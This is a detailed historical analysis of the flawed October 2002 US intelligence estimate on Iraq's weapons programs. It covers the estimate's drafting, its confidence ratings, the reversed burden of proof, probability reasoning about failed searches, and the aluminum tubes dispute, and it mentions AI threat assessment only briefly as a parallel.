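# The 2002 Iraq Weapons Estimate: Unrecorded Assumptions, Weak Sources and Dissent, and the Lessons for AI Threat Assessment

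## The October 2002 estimate and what was found in Iraq

On October 1, 2002, the U.S. intelligence agencies issued a joint classified estimate titled *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*. It concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program, and would probably have a nuclear weapon before the end of the decade. Ten days later Congress voted to authorize military force, and in March 2003 the United States and its allies invaded. Investigators who then searched the country found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no revived nuclear program. President George W. Bush appointed the WMD Commission to explain the error, and its *Case Study* states that "these assessments were all wrong."

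Few mistakes of this kind are so well documented. Official investigators read the reports the analysts had read, interviewed the analysts, and compared the estimate with what turned out to be true. The record is useful beyond Iraq because AI developers and government bodies now write similar assessments. They judge from incomplete evidence what an AI system could do, or help a person do, and nobody can yet check many of those judgments against the facts.

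### What a National Intelligence Estimate is

A National Intelligence Estimate, or NIE, is the most formal assessment that the US intelligence agencies produce together. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates*, a 2011 guide for members of Congress, describes how one is produced. The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts and outside experts, is responsible for the estimate and circulates terms of reference, which set the questions and divide up the drafting. One or more analysts write a draft. Senior officials from all the agencies then go through it together, a stage known as coordination. The heads of the agencies consider the result before it goes to the President, senior policymakers and the intelligence committees of Congress.

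An agency that disagrees can add a dissent, which the 2002 estimate labels an "alternative view", but the main text remains the official position of the head of the intelligence community. In 2002 the head was George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, who also ran the CIA.

An NIE usually builds on existing judgments rather than taking a fresh look at a question. According to a 2004 review by senior intelligence officials for the director, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the drafters of an NIE are usually the same analysts who wrote the earlier papers it draws on, and they mainly compile old judgments and debate points of disagreement. An error that the agencies already share can therefore remain in the finished estimate.

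Six bodies matter for the Iraq estimate:

- The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), whose weapons specialists worked in a center known as WINPAC, short for Weapons Intelligence, Nonproliferation and Arms Control.
- The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the Pentagon and the armed forces.
- The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR), a small office of analysts, which dissented on the nuclear program.
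- The Department of Energy (DOE), which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories and employs experts on centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. It agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program but doubted that certain aluminum tubes were part of it.
- The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center (NGIC), which studies the weapons of foreign armies, artillery rockets among them.
- Air Force intelligence, which dissented on the purpose of Iraq's drones.

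### Three weeks in September

Before September 2002 the agencies had never written an NIE devoted to Iraq's weapons programs, though they had written shorter joint papers. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Analysis of Iraq's Nuclear Program* lists a memorandum of October 1998 and an assessment of December 2000, the second requested by the National Security Council. The analysts also had little new evidence. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified records, UN weapons inspectors withdrew from Iraq in December 1998 and did not return until late November 2002, after the estimate was written.

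Senators pushed for an NIE during the debate about going to war. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate* gives the sequence. On September 9 Senator Richard Durbin wrote to Tenet asking for an NIE on Iraq's weapons programs, with an unclassified summary for the public. Bob Graham, then the committee's chairman, sent a broader request the next day that also covered Iraq's armed forces and Saddam Hussein's likely response to an attack. Senator Dianne Feinstein wrote to the President on September 13, and Senator Carl Levin wrote to Tenet on September 17. When Senator Richard Lugar remarked at a hearing that the President had no such estimate to go by, Tenet answered that earlier NIEs on the world missile threat had discussed Iraq, and that he saw the President six mornings a week.

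The National Intelligence Officer for Strategic and Nuclear Programs, who was in charge of the drafting, started work when he learned of Graham's letter and finished in three weeks. He told the committee that estimates normally take months, and an analyst from the Department of Energy put the usual time at four to six months. The council's vice chairman recalled that the CIA's congressional office and the committee had agreed on October 1 as the due date, but neither the office nor the committee had a document showing this.

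The committee concluded that the short deadline caused none of the estimate's fundamental flaws, though more time might have removed some minor inaccuracies. Most of the analysts it interviewed agreed that their main conclusions would have stayed the same, and some pointed out that much of the text came from papers the agencies had already coordinated. These recollections deserve some caution because the analysts were explaining a failure after the event. They do fit the way the agencies assembled the document, since a longer schedule would have given the same analysts more time with the same inherited judgments.

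The changes analysts wished they had made were more serious than "minor inaccuracies" suggests. The Key Judgments, the summary at the front of the estimate, state flatly that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons". Two CIA analysts told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the sentence should have begun with "we assess" or "we judge". A CIA nuclear analyst regretted that a line about Iraq "vigorously" seeking uranium had gone in without a caveat. An INR analyst disagreed with the judgment on drones but never joined the Air Force's dissent, which he attributed to the speed of the process. Another INR analyst said that the agencies had failed to coordinate the Key Judgments properly, so the summary did not reflect the body of the estimate, and that many readers read only the summary. Rewording would have shown readers that the conclusions were inferences, though it would not have made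 them true.

### The text and its confidence levels

The estimate became public in stages. The CIA issued an unclassified paper in October 2002, and the White House released the Key Judgments and a few further paragraphs in July 2003. The National Security Archive reported in *CIA Whites Out Controversial Estimate on Iraq Weapons* (2004) that when it requested the whole document, the CIA sent 93 pages, only 14 of which had any text. Later requests produced fuller versions in 2015 and 2018, both available at The Black Vault's *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction, October 2002*.

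The Key Judgments close with a list of confidence levels for selected judgments. A confidence level rates how well supported a judgment is; it is distinct from how probable the event is. The list has eight entries. Under "high confidence" the agencies put four:

- Iraq was continuing, and in some areas expanding, its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programs.
- The agencies were not detecting portions of these programs.
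- Iraq possessed banned chemical and biological weapons and missiles.
- Iraq could make a nuclear weapon within months to a year if it acquired enough weapons-grade material.

The estimate lists one judgment under "moderate confidence", that Iraq did not yet have a nuclear weapon or the material to make one but was likely to have a weapon by 2007 to 2009. The three low-confidence judgments all concern Saddam Hussein's intentions: when he would use weapons of mass destruction, whether he would attack the United States covertly, and whether in desperation he would share chemical or biological weapons with al-Qaeda.

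A common web transcription of the National Intelligence Council's *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002) misplaces the headings in this list, so the four high-confidence judgments appear under "moderate" and the moderate one under "low". This report follows the order in the Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document*, which reprints the text. That order agrees with the passages on nuclear weapons quoted in the US Senate Intelligence Committee's *Explaining Uncertainties*, and with its parallel passages on biological and chemical weapons.

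### What the search found

In May 2003 the Bush administration decided to set up the Iraq Survey Group, a team of about 1,500 people, to search Iraq for the weapons. Major General Keith Dayton of the DIA commanded it, and David Kay, a UN inspector after the 1991 Gulf War, led the search from June as special adviser. The group issued its comprehensive report on September 30, 2004. The estimate's main judgments and the group's findings, as the WMD Commission summarizes them, compare as follows.

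| Subject | Judgment in the estimate | Stated confidence | Finding after the war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear program | Iraq is rebuilding it (view of most agencies) | High, as one of several "continuing" programs | No sign of an attempt to rebuild after 1991; enrichment work essentially ended that year |
| Nuclear weapon | None yet; likely by 2007 to 2009 | Moderate | No revived program, and a steadily shrinking ability to revive one |
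| Biological weapons | Iraq has them, and has mobile plants to produce the agents | High for possession; no separate rating for the plants | No evidence of stockpiles or of mobile plants |
| Chemical weapons | Iraq has them, has resumed production, and probably holds 100 to 500 metric tons | High for possession; no separate rating for production or quantity | No substantial stockpiles; no credible sign of production after 1991 |
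| Missiles | Iraq has missiles that exceed the UN range limit of 150 km | High | Correct |
| Drones | Iraq is developing one that is probably meant to deliver biological agents | No separate rating | Wrong, according to the WMD Commission |

"No evidence" is weaker than proof of absence, and "no substantial stockpiles" allows for remnants but not for hundreds of tons. The survey group also had access to Iraq, which the analysts of 2002 lacked. It learned that only a handful of Saddam Hussein's closest advisers had known of some of his decisions to halt nuclear work and destroy his chemical and biological stocks. The WMD Commission therefore does not blame the agencies for failing to discover those decisions, but says they should have been "less wrong" and more candid about what they did not know.

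The agencies were right that Iraq was deploying two types of short-range missile, the al-Samoud and the Ababil-100, that could fly farther than the UN allowed. The commission calls this just about the only thing they got right, but they were also right that Iraq did not yet have a nuclear weapon, a judgment they made with only moderate confidence.

The wording of the confidence list made it hard to use. One high-confidence entry covers "chemical and biological weapons and missiles" together, but it was true only of the missiles. Another covers all four programs, although INR dissented on the nuclear one. The WMD Commission reports that the agencies had moderate confidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. But the only moderate entry in the list concerns when Iraq would have a weapon, and the continuing nuclear program appears in the first entry under "high". A policymaker reading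 the list in October 2002 could have concluded that the agencies' confidence in the rebuilding was either moderate or high.

The agencies also did not explain what the ratings meant. A National Intelligence University paper released in 2024 lists the Iraq estimate among several from the period that used confidence levels without clear definitions or criteria. A reader could not tell whether "high" referred to the quality of the sources, their number, or how firmly the analysts believed the conclusion. The second high-confidence entry shows the problem, because in it the agencies expressed high confidence about things they had not detected.

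The agencies admitted near the top of the Key Judgments that "we lack specific information on many key aspects of Iraq's WMD programs." They also said they had little specific information on the chemical stockpile, even though they estimated its tonnage. These admissions did not lower their confidence ratings. Readers of the unclassified version had even less help judging the claims because the CIA removed the confidence list, as the Carnegie Endowment (2004), a foreign policy think tank, pointed out.

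### The two inquiries

Most of what outsiders know about how the estimate was made comes from two official investigations, which had different tasks and different access. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence began its review in June 2003 and completed its first report, the *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), in July 2004. Its task was to establish whether the agencies' judgments were reasonable, objective and independent, and whether anyone had pressed analysts to change them. The staff received about 15,000 pages of assessments and source reports at the outset and more than 30,000 on later request, and interviewed over 200 people. They also asked the agencies for any intelligence that contradicted the conclusions. To judge the analysts on what they had known at the time, the staff ignored, as far as they could, what had turned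 up in Iraq after the invasion until they had finished with the prewar material. The committee assessed the accuracy of the judgments in a second phase and reported the results in *Postwar Findings about Iraq's WMD Programs and Links to Terrorism* (2006).

The White House refused to give the senators the President's Daily Briefs, the short intelligence articles that the President receives each morning. The President had asked the WMD Commission to find out how the agencies could have been so mistaken. The commission, which reported in March 2005, did see the briefs and judged them "more alarmist, and less nuanced" than the estimate. It also saw every document the agencies had used in reaching their judgments, and its staff interviewed hundreds of current and former officials. Both inquiries mainly blamed the agencies' own methods, and the commission found no evidence of political pressure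 on the analysts.

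## How a reasonable hypothesis became an unexamined assumption

US analysts had believed for more than ten years that Iraq was hiding weapons when they wrote the estimate. The WMD Commission considered the belief a fair starting point and criticized what the analysts later did with it. Its criticism depends on the difference between evidence, a hypothesis, an assumption and a presumption, which are easy to confuse:

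- Evidence is an observation that bears on whether a claim is true. In early 1995 UN inspectors showed Iraqi officials that in 1988 Iraq had imported more bacterial growth medium than its small civilian biotechnology industry could have used.
- A hypothesis is a possible explanation that further evidence could support or count against. Analysts supposed, from Iraq's record, that it probably still had hidden chemical and biological weapons.
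- An assumption is a proposition that a conclusion depends on and that the cited evidence does not establish. In October 1997 the Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee, a US interagency body, judged that Iraq would need five to seven years to make the material for a nuclear weapon, assuming some foreign help. The committee stated the assumption, so a reader could test it.
- A presumption is a hypothesis that people treat as true until someone disproves it. Analysts took it that sources who denied the existence of Iraqi weapons programs were lying or did not know.

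### Where the belief came from

In November 1990 the US agencies judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a formal, coordinated program and took this as a sign that there was none. After the Gulf War of 1991 they learned from defectors and other sources that Iraq had run a large program that pursued several methods of enriching uranium. Iraq had been much closer to a weapon than almost anyone had expected.

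This experience influenced their work for the next decade. The National Intelligence Council later observed that during 2002 analysts worried that they "may again be facing a surprise similar to the one in 1991." They had learned in 1991 that Iraq could hide a large program from them. That was a good reason to doubt that they could detect one, but it was not evidence that Iraq had one in 2002.

Iraq's behavior after the war gave them further grounds for suspicion. Hussein Kamil, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's military industries, had nuclear documents and equipment collected and moved around to keep them from the nuclear inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In 1991, on Saddam Hussein's orders, he also had Iraq's biological weapons destroyed without telling the inspectors. Iraq kept a biological plant at al-Hakam and concealed what it had been for.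 Because Iraq had destroyed the weapons without witnesses, it later had little means of proving that they were gone.

The deception nearly worked. According to Dawn's *How proof became a burden*, a newspaper commentary, UN inspectors in the summer of 1995 were only weeks away from a report clearing Iraq. Kamil defected in August, and his defection, together with the evidence about growth medium, led Iraq to admit that it had made biological weapons before the Gulf War. US agencies had estimated that Iraq might have produced up to 1,000 liters of biological agent. Iraq now declared 30,165 liters, along with 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads filled with agent.

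Analysts could read the events of 1995 in two ways. Iraq had deceived inspectors for four years and confessed only under pressure, so it might well still be hiding something. But Iraq also largely declared its old centrifuge program, and the Iraq Survey Group concluded after the 2003 invasion that it had become more cooperative after the defection. UN inspectors supervised the destruction of the al-Hakam facilities in 1996, which in the survey group's view effectively ended Iraq's ambition to mass-produce biological weapons. The US agencies took the first reading, a defensible choice given what they knew then, and judged in 1997 that Iraq was still concealing parts of its biological program.

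After the inspectors left in 1998, the agencies were much less likely to discover that they had chosen wrongly. Senator John Rockefeller, the Senate Intelligence Committee's vice chairman, wrote that the agencies lost a major source of information on the ground and failed to replace it with human sources. Their few reports from human sources contradicted each other. A 1998 assessment noted that some sources described low-level theoretical research for a nuclear weapon, while others said that all nuclear work had stopped.

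The analysts at first remained careful about the nuclear program. In 1999 the Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee wrote that it had no specific evidence that Iraq had begun rebuilding the program, though the inspectors' absence gave Iraq more opportunity for covert research. In December 2000 the agencies still saw no major steps toward a nuclear program. They were less careful about biological weapons. They had no reliable intelligence that production had resumed, yet in a 1999 NIE on biological weapons worldwide they judged that Iraq was probably continuing work to develop and produce them.

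### The reversed burden of proof

The commission found that the hypothesis of hidden weapons was "not unreasonable" but over time "hardened into a presumption". Analysts then shifted the burden of proof, requiring evidence that Iraq did not have the weapons.

This kind of shift matters most when there is little evidence. An analyst who is testing a hypothesis and finds no evidence either way must report that the question is open, but one who presumes the weapons exist can report that they do because nothing has disproved it.

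Iraq could hardly have met such a demand. *Issues for the US Intelligence Community* (Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues, 2005), a review by former senior intelligence officers for the Director of Central Intelligence, observes that a secretive regime has extreme difficulty proving a negative to people who already assume it is being deceptive.

The presumption also determined which sources analysts believed. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq 'Failures' Condemned* quotes the Senate committee's finding that analysts discounted sources who denied the programs existed and considered the information valuable when sources reported them. If five sources say that Iraq has a program and five say that it does not, an analyst who applies this rule ends up with five reports in favor and none against, whether or not the program exists.

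The agencies did not try to collect information that could have shown they were wrong. Around the time of the estimate, WINPAC, the CIA's weapons center, issued a detailed brief on what its analysts needed to know about Iraq's weapons. According to Kerr and colleagues, it was meant to expose gaps in knowledge about programs that the analysts believed were active and growing. Nobody took the size of the gaps as a reason to ask whether the programs were active. Kerr and colleagues consider the uncritical acceptance of established positions and assumptions the most important flaw in the agencies' methods. They add that the analysts relied heavily on information from before late 1998. Most of the evidence for the belief was therefore about four years old or older by 2002.

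Not everyone accepts that the belief hardened gradually. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) argued in a commentary that the agencies' unclassified assessments were fairly reasonable until 2002, and that the failure was therefore a sudden shift rather than the result of long-standing weaknesses in the system. The nuclear assessment of December 2000 supports this view. The biological assessments fit it less well, since by October 2001 WINPAC was already asserting that Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents. The Carnegie Endowment also wrote elsewhere that before 2002 most officials and experts, in the United States and abroad, thought Iraq likely had some hidden chemical or biological weapons. Both accounts can be true if the belief was old but the agencies dropped their qualifications late. When reports of aluminum tubes and mobile biological plants arrived in 2000 and 2001, analysts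 who already expected such things accepted the reports too easily.

### Denial and deception as an answer to everything

Intelligence officers use "denial and deception" to mean a target's efforts to hide what it has and plant false signs. Iraq had done both, so analysts were right to consider the possibility. They went wrong by using it to dismiss evidence that did not fit their assumption.

The aluminum tubes are one example. Iraq said they were for artillery rockets, and the Iraq Survey Group later concluded that this was true. But analysts at the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center called the explanation "a poorly disguised cover story", and the CIA told senior officials that Iraq had invented it to hide a nuclear purpose. They thus treated Iraq's explanation as further evidence against it. The commission remarks that in some quarters the claim about the tubes had become one that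 "literally could not be disproved".

Analysts reasoned in the same way about the mobile biological plants. One source reported that Iraq was filling warheads at a transportable facility near Baghdad. When satellite images showed no such facility, analysts assumed that Iraq was hiding it. They also explained away a contradiction in the account of their main source, a defector code-named Curveball, as Iraqi deception. In a memorandum for a senior policymaker, the CIA wrote of the plants that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM indicate they are well hidden." UNSCOM, the UN Special Commission, had inspected Iraq for biological and chemical weapons until 1998. According to the WMD Commission, the analysts seem never to have considered that the searches failed because there was nothing to find.

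The CIA and the DIA still used this explanation after the invasion. In a May 2003 paper on the supposed mobile plants, they repeated a source's claim that Iraq had designed the plants to produce agents while appearing to cooperate with inspectors. They also wrote that Iraq had disguised the process and the agents from the plants' own workers. Anyone who accepted both claims could not treat Iraqi cooperation or a worker's denial as evidence that the plants were not built to produce agents.

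The analysts had no serious explanation for why Iraq might behave deceptively without having weapons, though the record of 1991 to 1995 contains one. Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons by then but was still hiding a plant, documents and its past weapons work. The CIA conceded much of this in a 2006 review titled *Misreading Intentions*, which the National Security Archive (2012) obtained. It blamed analysts for failing to look at Iraq's deceptive behavior "through an Iraqi prism", from the standpoint of a paranoid dictatorship. If Iraq would have obstructed inspectors with or without weapons, then its obstruction was weak evidence of whether it had them.

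### How much a failed search should count

Under probability theory, the fruitless searches could not have raised the probability that the weapons existed. A search can miss weapons that exist, but it is certain to fail if there are none, provided that searchers do not report weapons that are not there. Failure is therefore at least as likely without weapons as with them, so a failed search lowers the probability that they exist or, if it had no chance of succeeding, leaves it unchanged.

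Let p be the probability of weapons before the searches, d the chance that one search finds weapons that exist, and n the number of independent searches. After n failures the probability is:

p(1 − d)^n / [p(1 − d)^n + (1 − p)]

Take a starting probability of 0.9 and ten searches, each with a 10% chance of finding real weapons. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from any agency. If there are weapons, all ten searches miss them with probability 0.9^10, or about 0.35. The formula then gives 0.314 / (0.314 + 0.1), or about 0.76. The result depends heavily on how good the searches are:

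| Chance that one search finds real weapons (illustrative) | Probability of weapons after ten failures, starting from 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 |
| 2% | 0.88 |
| 10% | 0.76 |
| 30% | 0.20 |

The CIA's sentence about fruitless searches is persuasive because it is partly correct. Suppose, again only for illustration, that analysts start with a probability of 0.45 that Iraq has mobile plants and hides them well, 0.45 that it has them and hides them badly, and 0.1 that it has none. Each search has a 2% chance of finding a well-hidden plant and a 30% chance of finding a badly hidden one. After ten failed searches, the probability of well-hidden plants rises from 0.45 to about 0.77. But the probability that Iraq has any plants falls from 0.9 to about 0.79, and the probability that it has none roughly doubles, to about 0.21. The searches did indicate that the plants were well hidden if they existed,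 but the CIA omitted that condition.

The best defense of the analysts uses the same arithmetic. The agencies had learned twice, in 1991 and in 1995, that Iraq was good at hiding things. If each search had only a 2% chance of success, ten failures should have lowered their probability that Iraq had weapons from 0.90 to 0.88, a change nobody would notice in a written assessment. The searches may also not have been independent, since a method of concealment that defeats one inspection will often defeat the next. If so, ten failures count for less than the formula implies. An analyst who began with good reason to suspect Iraq could have reviewed all of UNSCOM's failed searches and still reasonably thought that Iraq probably had weapons.

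Charles Wolf, in *Looking Backward and Forward*, extends this defense to the search after the invasion. He argues that a failure to find weapons does not by itself show that the estimate was wrong, because an unlikely outcome can follow a sound forecast and Iraq could have destroyed the weapons or moved them abroad before anyone looked. But searchers in an occupied country have a much better chance of finding what is there. In a January 2004 article that Brookings later posted, Kenneth Pollack quotes David Kay, who led the search, as saying that everyone who went in had expected deployed weapons to be easier to find. Those who had expected an easy search had more reason to change their minds when it failed. The military analyst Anthony Cordesman told Fox News in 2003, months into the search, that he thought it unlikely that Iraq had simply hidden its weapons too well.

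Wolf's general point is sound, so the estimate should be judged by the evidence available in 2002. The Senate committee did so. According to the Los Angeles Times, the committee's staff searched some 45,000 pages and found no "unambiguous" piece of intelligence pointing to continued weapons production. John McLaughlin, then the CIA's deputy director, replied that the judgments were "not unreasonable" when the agencies made them, but granted that the agencies could have done better.

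If Iraq was good at hiding weapons, analysts had reason to keep suspecting it and to change their minds only slightly after each failed search. But concealment did not justify treating the failed searches as evidence that the weapons existed, or stating the Key Judgments on chemical and biological weapons without qualification. The better Iraq was at hiding things, the less the agencies could know about its current programs, and the more their conclusion depended on what Iraq had done years before. They could have told policymakers that Iraq probably still had weapons and that the main reason for thinking so was its history.

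The defense was also weaker by early 2003, because UN inspectors had returned and spent months searching sites across the country without finding banned stocks. The searches gave the agencies their first new results on the ground in four years, but CIA analysts kept the assumptions they had held since the early 1990s.

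## The aluminum tubes: what they could do and what they were for

In March 2001 the US agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminum tubes abroad. The tubes gave them an object they could measure, after more than two years with almost no new evidence about Iraq's nuclear work. *Iraq's Aluminum Tubes* (Albright, 2003) reports that the CIA took the order as its first "in your hands" proof of a centrifuge program. Albright, a nuclear weapons specialist, had publicly criticized the CIA's case before the war, and he relied partly on unnamed officials.

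Iraq ordered 60,000 tubes from a Chinese manufacturer through a trading company in Jordan, at about $15 each. About 2,000 tubes left Hong Kong in May 2001, and the Jordanian government seized them on arrival. A year and a half later, the tubes were the main evidence for the estimate's judgment that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program.

The agencies had to judge whether Iraq could make centrifuges out of the tubes and whether it wanted them for that purpose. Engineers can answer the first question by measuring and testing a tube, without knowing anything about the buyer. To answer the second, analysts have to compare the buyer's possible uses for the tubes and check which one best fits the order and the buyer's other purchases.

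Every agency agreed that Iraq could use the tubes in centrifuges, but they disagreed about whether it meant to. According to the WMD Commission, the CIA told policymakers about the disagreement and added that all the agencies thought the tubes could work in centrifuges. That agreement led many analysts at the CIA and the DIA to think the tubes were the evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program.

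### What a centrifuge rotor does

Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. To raise that share, engineers turn the uranium into a gas and feed it into a centrifuge, whose rotor is a thin-walled tube, closed at both ends, that spins at very high speed. The heavier molecules move toward the wall, and the gas nearer the center becomes slightly richer in uranium-235. Each centrifuge enriches only a little gas, so a weapons program needs thousands of them, connected by pipes into cascades.

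A faster rotor separates the uranium better, but it is also more likely to tear itself apart. In a thin spinning ring the stress is approximately:

stress = density × (wall speed)²

The thickness of the wall does not appear in the formula. A thicker wall contains more metal to carry the load, but the extra metal adds just as much load. Designers therefore want a thin wall made of something light and strong. In a rocket motor the tube has to hold in the pressure of burning propellant, and the stress is approximately:

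stress = gas pressure × radius ÷ wall thickness

A thicker wall does help here. The walls of Iraq's tubes were 3.3 mm thick, and the two sides argued for months about whether that was too thick for a rotor or for a rocket.

### How well the tubes fitted a rocket

Iraq already had a rocket that used such tubes. In the 1980s it bought the Medusa, a helicopter rocket, from Italy, made a ground-launched copy called the Nasser 81, and imported 160,000 tubes for the copy. Iraq declared the rocket and its aluminum to international inspectors in 1996. The dimensions below come from Albright.

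| Tube | Length | Outer diameter | Wall | Material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's order of 2000–2001 | 900 mm | 81 mm | 3.3 mm | 7075-T6 aluminum |
| Nasser 81 rocket | 900 mm | 81 mm | 3.3 mm | 7075 aluminum |
| Beams centrifuge rotor (US, 1940s) | 1,016 mm | about 90 mm | about 6.3 mm | Older aluminum alloy |
| Zippe centrifuge rotors (1950s) | Under 500 mm | 58 to 100 mm | 0.3 to 1 mm | Older aluminum alloy |

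The CIA and the DIA thought it possible but highly unlikely that the tubes were rocket parts. They regarded the alloy, 7075-T6, as a sign of nuclear use. It is very strong, and Iraq needed UN approval to import such tubing for any purpose. But rocket engineers at the US Defense Department said Russia, Switzerland and twelve other countries had made rockets from the same alloy. The US Navy's Mark 66 rocket motor also uses it.

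The manufacturing tolerances were harder to explain, and they were poor evidence for either use. Iraq wanted very tight tolerances, meaning that the tubes could differ only slightly from their specified size. CIA and DIA analysts reasoned that nobody would pay for such precision in a rocket. The Department of Energy (DOE) agreed that it seemed excessive for a rocket but found it just as odd for a centrifuge. The tolerances were looser than those Iraq had used for its own earlier centrifuges, and Iraq would have had to machine the tubes heavily before using them as rotors, so paying for exact dimensions made little sense. DOE also pointed out that inexperienced engineers who copy someone else's equipment often specify tighter tolerances than they need.

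The price was even weaker evidence. In the estimate, the agencies wrote that Iraq had paid "up to" $17.50 a tube and took this high price as a sign that the purchase was a high priority. But a US manufacturer quoted DOE $19.27 a tube, without the tight tolerances. At $17.50, Iraq was paying about 9% less than an American customer would have paid for a less exact product.

### The argument that Iraq would build what it could

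The CIA had a serious answer to the objection that the tubes would make a poor centrifuge. Iraq's best prewar centrifuge had a carbon-fiber rotor and a European design, and German engineers had helped build it. The only centrifuges Iraq had built without extensive foreign help used aluminum rotors. WINPAC, the CIA's weapons center, argued that Iraq would build what it could, even if better designs existed. Under sanctions and without German advisers, Iraq might well go back to a crude design that its own engineers understood.

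Other evidence supported this reasoning. Before the Gulf War, Iraq had worked on aluminum rotors with walls more than 3 mm thick, including one with walls more than 6 mm thick, so thick walls did not rule out a centrifuge. Iraq was also trying to buy magnets and balancing machines, which worried even DOE. NGIC, the Army's center for foreign weapons, advised that the tubes were very unlikely to be for rockets, which left few other explanations for anyone who trusted that advice.

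DOE replied that the old designs had never produced anything useful. Jesse Beams, the American physicist one of them is named after, never got his centrifuge beyond a pilot plant. According to Albright, Iraq ran two experimental machines of this type and abandoned the design in 1989 before putting any uranium gas into them. The CIA also compared the tubes with the centrifuges of Gernot Zippe, who had worked on enrichment in the Soviet Union. The tubes' inner diameter was close to that of one of his centrifuges, but his walls were much thinner. The CIA argued that his published report could imply a wall of up to 2.8 mm, but DOE disagreed. The 2004 Senate inquiry found that the CIA had been wrong to say the dimensions matched a publicly available centrifuge design from the 1950s, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*.

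According to Albright, the CIA's main centrifuge analyst defended the comparison at the IAEA in Vienna in July 2001. DOE experts had pointed out that he had left the end caps and an internal baffle out of his calculation of the rotor's weight. He added them and reduced the wall thickness from 3.3 mm to 1 mm to keep the weight down. His argument now assumed that Iraq would cut each tube to length and machine away most of its wall. Some critics concluded that the CIA was designing a centrifuge around the tubes.

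The CIA's argument could explain why Iraq might settle for aluminum, but not why it would choose tubes 900 mm long with an outer diameter of 81 mm and a wall 3.3 mm thick. Its engineers would have had to change two of those three dimensions before they could use the tubes in centrifuges.

### The laboratory tests and the numbers

WINPAC asked DOE's Oak Ridge National Laboratory to test the tubes. Oak Ridge concluded that Iraq could enrich uranium with rotors of this diameter, but not well. Iraq's prewar prototype centrifuge had four to five times the separating power, and Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of the weaker machines to make enough enriched uranium for one weapon a year.

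The WMD Commission says Iraq was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 centrifuges, which could have supplied eight to ten weapons a year. The figure makes sense if Iraq cut each tube to make two rotors. Albright calculates that a rotor of this diameter would be less than about 400 mm long, so 60,000 tubes would make 120,000 rotors. DOE pointed out that no country pursuing a weapon had ever run so many centrifuges.

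CIA analysts took the size of the order as evidence that Iraq was planning an enormous centrifuge plant. But for 25,000 centrifuges, Iraq would have had to obtain not only rotors but also 50,000 bearings, 50,000 end caps and 25,000 outer casings, many of them made from materials it could not legally import. The agencies detected no such purchases. They should have expected to notice some, because Iraq had made so little effort to hide the tube order. A rocket factory, though, could have used the tubes. Iraq was making about 10,000 rockets a year, so 60,000 tubes would have lasted six years.

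WINPAC also hired a contractor to find out whether the tubes were strong enough to spin. The first test reportedly reached 60,000 revolutions per minute. The agencies mentioned it in the estimate as a rough indication that the tubes were suitable, and said that tests at higher speeds would follow. Stress rises with the square of the speed, so it is 2.25 times as high at 90,000 revolutions per minute as at 60,000.

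Later tests, in January 2003, did not settle the dispute. The contractor's first results suggested that the tubes were too weak. The CIA objected that the results did not separate failures of the tubes from failures of the test equipment, and the contractor then issued a correction with new data. The CIA believed the new data proved the tubes strong enough for 90,000 revolutions, but DOE did not. A former senior intelligence official told the WMD Commission that the tests were "like throwing a lighted match into gasoline". Even a flawless test could have shown only that Iraq could make rotors from the tubes, which all the agencies already accepted, and not what Iraq wanted the tubes for.

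### From "could" to "is for"

The National Intelligence Council's Key Judgments contain claims about both what the tubes could do and what they were for. In one passage, most agencies refer to Iraq's attempts to obtain tubes "for centrifuge rotors", as though that purpose were not in dispute. In another, "all agencies agree" that about 25,000 centrifuges based on tubes of this size could produce enough uranium for two weapons a year. The dissenters could accept this second statement because it is only about capability. But a reader who saw it in a list of reasons to fear Iraq's nuclear program could easily think that all the agencies believed the tubes were meant for centrifuges.

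Officials went further in public. On September 8, 2002, Condoleezza Rice, the President's national security adviser, said on television that the tubes "really are only suited for nuclear weapons programs", a claim no agency had made. In a public dossier later that month, the British government distinguished what the tubes could be used for from what they were meant for. It said the aluminum was under export control because of its potential use in centrifuges, but that there was "no definitive intelligence evidence that it is destined for a nuclear program."

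A short calculation shows how little the agreed capability could prove. When two explanations compete, evidence changes the odds between them as follows:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the tubes are for centrifuges ÷ chance of the evidence if they are for rockets)

Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst starts out thinking the tubes are four times as likely to be for centrifuges as for rockets. Suppose also that someone building centrifuges would have a 1-in-100 chance of ordering tubes with exactly these dimensions, and someone making more Nasser 81 rockets a 1-in-2 chance. The odds that the tubes are for centrifuges then fall from 4 to 0.08, or a probability of about 7%. The tubes could serve as rotors, but that shows only that the chance of a centrifuge builder ordering them is above zero.

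The result changes if Iraq deliberately copied the rocket's dimensions to disguise a centrifuge program. If that raises the 1-in-100 chance to 1 in 4, the probability of centrifuges is about 67%. The CIA's argument therefore depended on this "cover story", for which the agency had no independent evidence. A disguise would also have been of limited use, because Iraq could not legally import the tubes for rockets either. Ja'far Diya Ja'far, who had run Iraq's enrichment program before 1991, made a similar point after the invasion, saying that Iraq had difficulty importing any goods.

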